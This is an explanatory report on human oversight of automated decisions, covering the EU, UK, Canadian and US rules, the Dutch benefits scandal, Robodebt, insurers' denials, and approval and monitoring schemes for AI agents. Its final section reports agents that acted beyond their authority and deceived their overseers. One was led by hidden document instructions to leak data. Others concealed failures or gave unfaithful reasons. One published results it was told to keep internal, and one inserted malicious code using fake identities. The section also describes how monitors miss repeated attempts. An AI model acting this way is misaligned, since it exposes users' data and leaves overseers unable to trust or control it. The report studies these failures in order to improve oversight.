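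A large majority of countries could also write a treaty outside the convention, as happened with landmines in 1997. Russia and the United States could refuse to join, as they did then. The treaty might still make the weapons less acceptable and harder to buy, but it would not bind the countries most likely to use them.

### Limits, approval and review

A person can control a machine by setting limits beforehand, approving an action at the time, or reviewing it afterwards. When there is too little time for a person to make a real decision, only limits and review can work.

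| System | Limits beforehand | Approval at the time | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Roads, speeds and weather | Once the car has stopped and asks for advice | Crash investigations |
| Reactor protection | Conditions that trigger a shutdown | For actions that can wait, often 30 minutes | Incident reports |
| Missile defence | Types of target, area and hours of use | Only if there is enough warning | Inquiries into mistaken attacks |
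| Nuclear launch | Rules on who may give the order | Essential | Too late |

Irreversible harm also weakens review, because an inquiry after a death can only protect other people. The safety of urgent, irreversible actions therefore depends mostly on limits set in advance. The people who set them have to predict the situation, and brief permission to defend a ship on the open sea requires far fewer predictions than week-long permission to attack vehicles in a city. Limits on the place, duration and number of attacks reduce the harm if the predictions are wrong.

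A limit can also give a person more time. A car that detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead reaches it in about 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h, but in 12 seconds at 60 km/h.

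## What do laws require of the human reviewer, and does the requirement work?

Pilots and radiologists follow rules written for their own sector, but people who review automated decisions about jobs, loans or benefits mostly come under general laws. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, and privacy rules in California, add safeguards when nobody took a real part in a decision. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, and government policies in Canada and the United States require human oversight when a decision has serious consequences.

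If safeguards apply only when no human took part in a decision, an organisation can avoid them by adding a person, and the easiest person to add is one who approves everything. The result is nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | How an organisation shows compliance | Status in late 2026 |
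|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision | Its own records and impact assessment | In force since 2018 |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Intervene if the affected person asks | Its own records and safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
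| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces human decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Interpret the output, weigh it with other information and change the decision | Risk assessment and notices | Duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI in a listed high-risk area or a regulated product | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it | Developer's conformity assessment, user's logs | Starts in December 2027 and August 2028 |
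| Canada's federal directive | A federal decision at impact level III or IV | Make the final decision | Published impact assessment | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a federal decision affecting rights or safety | Oversee the system and intervene | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Compliance deadline was April 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI in listed areas such as health care, hiring and lending | Supervise the system | Records of its safeguards | In force since January 2026, without fines for at least a year |

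### Laws that apply when nobody took part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

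A reviewer's signature alone does not exempt an automated decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), European guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that the guidelines also forbid "fabricating human involvement", but says that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

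The leading judgment on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal how it had weighted the factors. It said its customers made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating such a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules would not cover SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

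It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision, as the benefits agency does, because the gap in protection that concerned the court involved three parties. How often people follow a score is also an imperfect test of human involvement. If the agency's system is right 98 percent of the time, a careful caseworker and one who never opens a file will both agree with it in almost every case.

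The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital rules in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the changes would have weakened Article 22, but that a draft compromise among member states dropped this part.

The UK has already relaxed its version through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British benefits agency could therefore *suspend and notify* more easily using bank records than medical records.

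A decision counts as solely automated under the UK law if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The intelligence services have a weaker test. The rules on automation don't apply to their decisions if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so a reviewer who never uses that opportunity would satisfy the test.

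The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many employers described their tools as decision support, although often nobody took a meaningful part in the decision. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but the findings suggest that human review can be nominal even when an employer doesn't intend to evade the law. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

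California's privacy rules define human involvement more precisely. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a person, a business must generally warn people beforehand and let them opt out, or offer an appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. In September 2026, California also adopted a law against firing workers based solely on an AI's decision, which would normally take effect the following January.

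### Laws that apply because the stakes are high

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Its oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

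Awareness is weak protection. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in Qazi and colleagues' first chatbot trial despite their training in AI.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use.

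Neither article sets a minimum time for review or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" could mean enough time to read the file, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether it does.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate.

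None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A public authority that already uses a high-risk system may have until August 2030.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making links the human role more directly to the stakes. Federal departments complete a questionnaire about each system, and the score places it at one of four levels:

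| Impact level | Expected effects of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High impact, hard to reverse and continuing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision |

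Departments publish their answers, so outsiders can question them. But departments assess their own systems, and strong answers about risk reduction lower a system's score by 15 percent. A score of 55 out of 100 drops to about 47, which moves the system from level III to level II. At that level the department no longer needs a person to make the decision, even though a wrong decision would do the same harm.

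In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for federal decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. So a system remains in this "high-impact" category even if a caseworker signs the decision. Agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies that had not done so by April 2026 had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a claimant can't sue under it.

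South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that provide high-impact AI to manage its risks, document what they have done and have people supervise it. The act leaves companies considerable freedom over how to organise that supervision.

### The argument that oversight policies do harm

The most thorough criticism of such rules comes from Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they can make matters worse. His argument can be set out like this:

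1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People cannot do this reliably.
3. Because policymakers assume that people can, adding a reviewer makes flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, agencies and vendors can blame the reviewer who failed to stop it.
5. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and can protect agencies and vendors instead of the public.

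The second premise is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers missed many errors but usually caught some, and the results depended on their skill, their information and the type of error. However, Green's argument still works with a weaker premise. If an agency doesn't know whether its reviewers catch 10 or 80 percent of errors, it has no good reason to rely on them as a safeguard.

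The third premise is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what agencies would have done if they could not have added a reviewer. Some might have abandoned the algorithm, and others might have used it without review. The ICO's findings fit the premise, since employers who thought of their tools as decision support overlooked the safeguards that automated decisions require.

For the fourth premise, Green draws on Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Its examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where the operators made mistakes but the design had put them in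 a difficult position.

Oversight laws do not have to put the blame on the caseworker. Under the GDPR and the AI Act, regulators fine the organisation rather than the caseworker, but the organisation can still discipline her for a wrongful suspension that she had nine minutes to prevent.

### When review failed

#### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers were not told why an application had scored high, so they could not check the basis for a score even when they disagreed with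 it.

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. The country's data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

Better review of the model's scores would have prevented only part of the harm. Officials also demanded full repayment from parents who had made small mistakes. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019, so a reviewer who followed the court's interpretation of the rules could still have ruined a family.

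#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Where the two did not match, it often averaged the annual figure over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. The agency then expected her to disprove the resulting debt.

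In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, presents Robodebt as a failure of motivation. Staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The scheme also removed much of the human work involved in earlier investigations and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

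In 2021, Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The scheme's error was to treat average income as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Checking each calculation would not have helped much, because the arithmetic was usually right. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages this way might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. Preventing the harm required someone with the power to stop the whole scheme.

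The Dutch affair supports Green's claim that a reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable. Robodebt supports it less well, because the government reduced human checking instead of relying on it. Neither case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since the inquiries mainly blamed ministers, senior officials and institutions. Assigning that blame took years, however, and until then the authorities blamed the claimants.

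#### Insurers and 1.2-second denials

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had identified mismatches between the diagnosis and the test or treatment, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it was used mostly for low-cost procedures that patients had already received.

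Another insurer, UnitedHealth, faces a lawsuit over a tool that predicts how long older patients need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90 percent error rate, because patients who appealed its denials won about nine times out of ten. But they also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Those patients probably have unusually strong cases, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure the tool's overall accuracy. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and that the company's doctors make the coverage decisions.

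In 2025, federal judges allowed parts of the lawsuits against both insurers to proceed. In the UnitedHealth case, the surviving claims rest partly on the insurer's promise to patients that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. The judges did not decide whether the allegations were true.

California responded with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. It allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and it requires AI used in the process to take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Requiring a licensed professional adds little in a case like Cigna's, where licensed doctors had already signed the denials. The requirement to consider the patient's circumstances is more useful, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, and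 it doesn't govern the Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, which fall under federal rules that also require decisions based on the individual patient.

### Making oversight more than nominal

#### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the human and let the algorithm decide. Spatola also recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it for some time.

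The benefits agency could meet such a requirement by publishing how many planted errors its caseworkers catch. If they caught only 30 of 100, the agency would have to improve the review or justify the system without relying on it. An outside auditor should choose the errors, because an agency that sets its own test could make it easy.

M-25-21 comes closest to requiring this. Agencies must test the AI and assess its operators' training, but the memo sets no standard for how many errors operators must catch. A test of caseworkers also wouldn't have exposed Robodebt if the test's designers had treated income averaging as correct. An agency therefore needs a separate legal check of the rule its system applies.

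The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding automatically. This would reduce the incentive for nominal review, because the organisation would gain nothing by adding a person who only signs. But "heavily" is hard to define, because agreement rates don't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

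#### Power, time and motivation

A right to override is of little use if managers discourage people from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The software can also be an obstacle. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person. She complains that the AI model determines how much correction or frustration from a user counts as normal, which can force the user to start over.

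The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that organisations limit each reviewer's workload, let operators halt the entire system without fear of reprisal, and have more than one person independently review decisions with serious effects. It also recommends measuring how many errors reviewers detect. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, so completing it doesn't prove that an organisation has complied with the law.

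Time limits are relatively easy to enforce. If the software records when a reviewer opens a file and when she decides, an inspector can spot a batch of one-second reviews without judging any individual case. A very short review time is good evidence that the review was nominal, but a long review may still be careless, since a file can sit open while nobody reads it.

Reviewers who have authority and time may still fail to protect the people affected. EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer's doctor may have similar incentives, so a law that gives her more control may not help patients unless somebody outside the company can examine her decisions.

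#### A separate right to appeal

An appeal can reveal facts missing from the file, such as why a claimant has funeral money in her account. It also protects people when the first reviewer is careless or biased. UK law therefore gives people separate rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a solely automated decision. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, adds that human review should be timely, which for a tenant means before the rent is due.

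Decisions should be checked before they take effect, even when people can appeal them. If the UnitedHealth plaintiffs' figures are right, only two in 1,000 patients appeal. People may not know that a machine was involved or how to object, and an organisation can mistake the lack of appeals for evidence of accuracy. Random checks should therefore include decisions that nobody appealed.

The person who hears the appeal must be able to question the rule as well as the facts. For years, Dutch parents could go to court, but while judges accepted that a small mistake justified full repayment, parents who proved their mistake was small still had to repay everything.

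## How much approval should AI agents need?

Most laws and experiments on human oversight concern a machine that gives one answer for a person to review. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools to search files, run programs, change records or send messages. Anyone who wants human oversight of an agent has to decide which steps need a person's approval.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its recommendation system with an agent that investigates each doubtful claim from start to finish. The agent takes 20 actions per claim, which include requesting and comparing bank records, writing to the claimant, updating the file and suspending the payment. The agency's 300 claims a day then produce 6,000 actions, or 1,000 per caseworker. If caseworkers have to approve every action, they have 27 seconds for each one, instead of the nine minutes they had for each file.

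### Harm that no single step reveals

A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

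Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
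| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took longer than the 27 seconds a caseworker would have.

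The approver may also have to rely on the agent's account of its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the facts from a separate recorder. But software still has to work out the combined effect, and theirs detected only 89 percent of violations in a test, so the approver would get no warning about the rest.

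### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate the levels with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

| Level | The user's role | How the work is divided | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The agent summarises reports that the user opens |
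| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views | The agent revises its plan after the user comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs permission | The agent chooses the data and asks only for a password or a final confirmation |
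| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its ability, so the same agent could work at any of these levels. A developer who builds a more capable agent can still make it consult the user at every step. Feng and colleagues consider the operator level suitable for high-stakes expert work and the approver level suitable for tasks with many low-stakes decisions.

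The approver level covers very different arrangements. One agent might need permission for every payment, and another only for payments above £10,000. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, each agent is at level 5 for the actions that need approval and much higher for the others. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action and how to stop users from approving without thinking.

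They also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A certificate could show that an agent asks for permission, but it couldn't show whether anyone reads the requests.

### What users do with permission requests

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

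Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching for problems. Users' interruptions of the agent are weak evidence of this, because only 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more help.

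According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Most requests may be safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline in attention that developers call *approval fatigue*.

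An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human approver to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked in this experiment by less than one percentage point.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if people let it run longer. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Willison also points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the commands.

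The wording of approval requests seems to matter as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a technical command but not its effect on the files.

### When output doubles but reviewers don't

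Developers can also review an agent's finished work instead of its individual actions. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled.

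The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the company had also grown, there were later about 310 changes for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

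Despite this, the share of changes that developers accepted into the code stayed flat, as did the share they later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because developers reverse only the mistakes that somebody notices. The steady acceptance rate is even weaker evidence, since lenient reviewers accept more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

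*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human review can become overloaded long before anything visibly fails. The company's main measure of success, the number of completed changes, would not have revealed such an overload. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, changes with traces of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get human review than other changes. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

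### Four ways to divide the approvals

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey by Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they can't easily inspect or control. Several arrangements fall between these two.

#### Every action

Having a person approve every action can work for a short task with a few serious steps. The experiment with the testers suggests that in a long task, people will miss most of the dangerous actions, and miss more as the requests accumulate.

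#### Only irreversible or outward-facing actions

Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of actions by agents using its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the agents' actions are in software engineering, so the irreversible share in a benefits agency would probably be much higher. If the agency required approval only for letters and suspensions, each caseworker would have 100 requests a day instead of 1,000, with four and a half minutes for each. She would still need to see the agent's earlier steps, because the danger may lie in how it produced the letter.

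Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some decided whether to approve each action, and others relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

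The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. It is unclear why this group approved more than people who saw every request, but the result suggests that a rule protects users mainly when it decides in advance whether an action is allowed. An agency that never wants an agent to change a claimant's bank details should prohibit the change instead of asking a caseworker each time.

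#### A plan

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of these rejections probably reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they show that people engage more with plans. A plan also lets people question the approach. Suppose an agent proposes to suspend every claimant who doesn't answer a letter within five days. A caseworker could object that people in hospital need longer, and so protect all of them. She would be less likely to think of this while approving 1,000 separate steps.

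Approving an agent's plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it, so a person or another system still has to compare the agent's actions with the plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

#### An automated monitor that calls a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on an AI agent's actions. Actions the software classifies as safe, such as reading files, go ahead. A fast filter examines the rest, and anything it flags gets a slower review. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

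In tests on real actions, an early version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary ones and missed 17 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. The miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

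A monitor can make a person's job easier by raising the share of real problems among the cases she sees. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the monitor sends everything it blocks to a caseworker. At the rates above, she would see about eight dangerous actions and 40 safe ones, instead of ten dangerous actions among 10,000. But nobody would review the two dangerous actions that the monitor missed.

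Persistence is a further problem. If an agent tries three harmful routes to the same goal, and the monitor has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 43 percent:

1 − 0.83³ = 0.43

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is one minus the chance that the monitor stops all three. A monitor that recognises the repeated attempts as one effort could make success less likely.

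OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an attempt to build such a monitor. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and it sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. It once posted results on a public site, although its user had told it to share them only internally. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

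OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor flags a possible violation, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and a test based on known failures can't show how well the monitor handles new ones.

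An agent may also try to deceive the people who approve its work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an agent in one of its tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to get the code approved.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and add a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may favour such summaries, leaving later users less to examine.

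The evidence for this argument is uneven. The testers' falling refusal rate supports the claim about attention, but people can recover from tiredness by taking a break. The colonoscopy studies conflict on how likely a lasting loss of skill is. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, which they infer from related findings such as users' preference for AI systems that agree with them.

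Developers reply that constant requests make approval meaningless. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters.

Both sides want to save approvals for decisions that need human judgement, group related actions together and let software do routine checks. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools are not enough, and that organisations should also protect overseers' attention and skill, for example with breaks and regular practice without AI. They also say that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. This condition is hard to meet with a personal agent, because the user who is supposed to look for reasons to stop the task also wants it finished.

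The main uncertainty is what happens when requests become rare. A caseworker who gets two alerts a month won't suffer from approval fatigue, but she may no longer know the work well enough to judge them. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Most of the data also come from programming, where people can test the results and often undo mistakes. Anthropic notes that people may come to trust agents more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the work can take much more effort.

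Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. The benefits agency should treat suspensions the same way. The agent could gather records and send routine letters under a monitor's supervision, following a plan a caseworker has approved. Each suspension would wait until a caseworker had seen the original evidence. With six caseworkers handling 300 suspensions a day, each caseworker would again have nine minutes per suspension.
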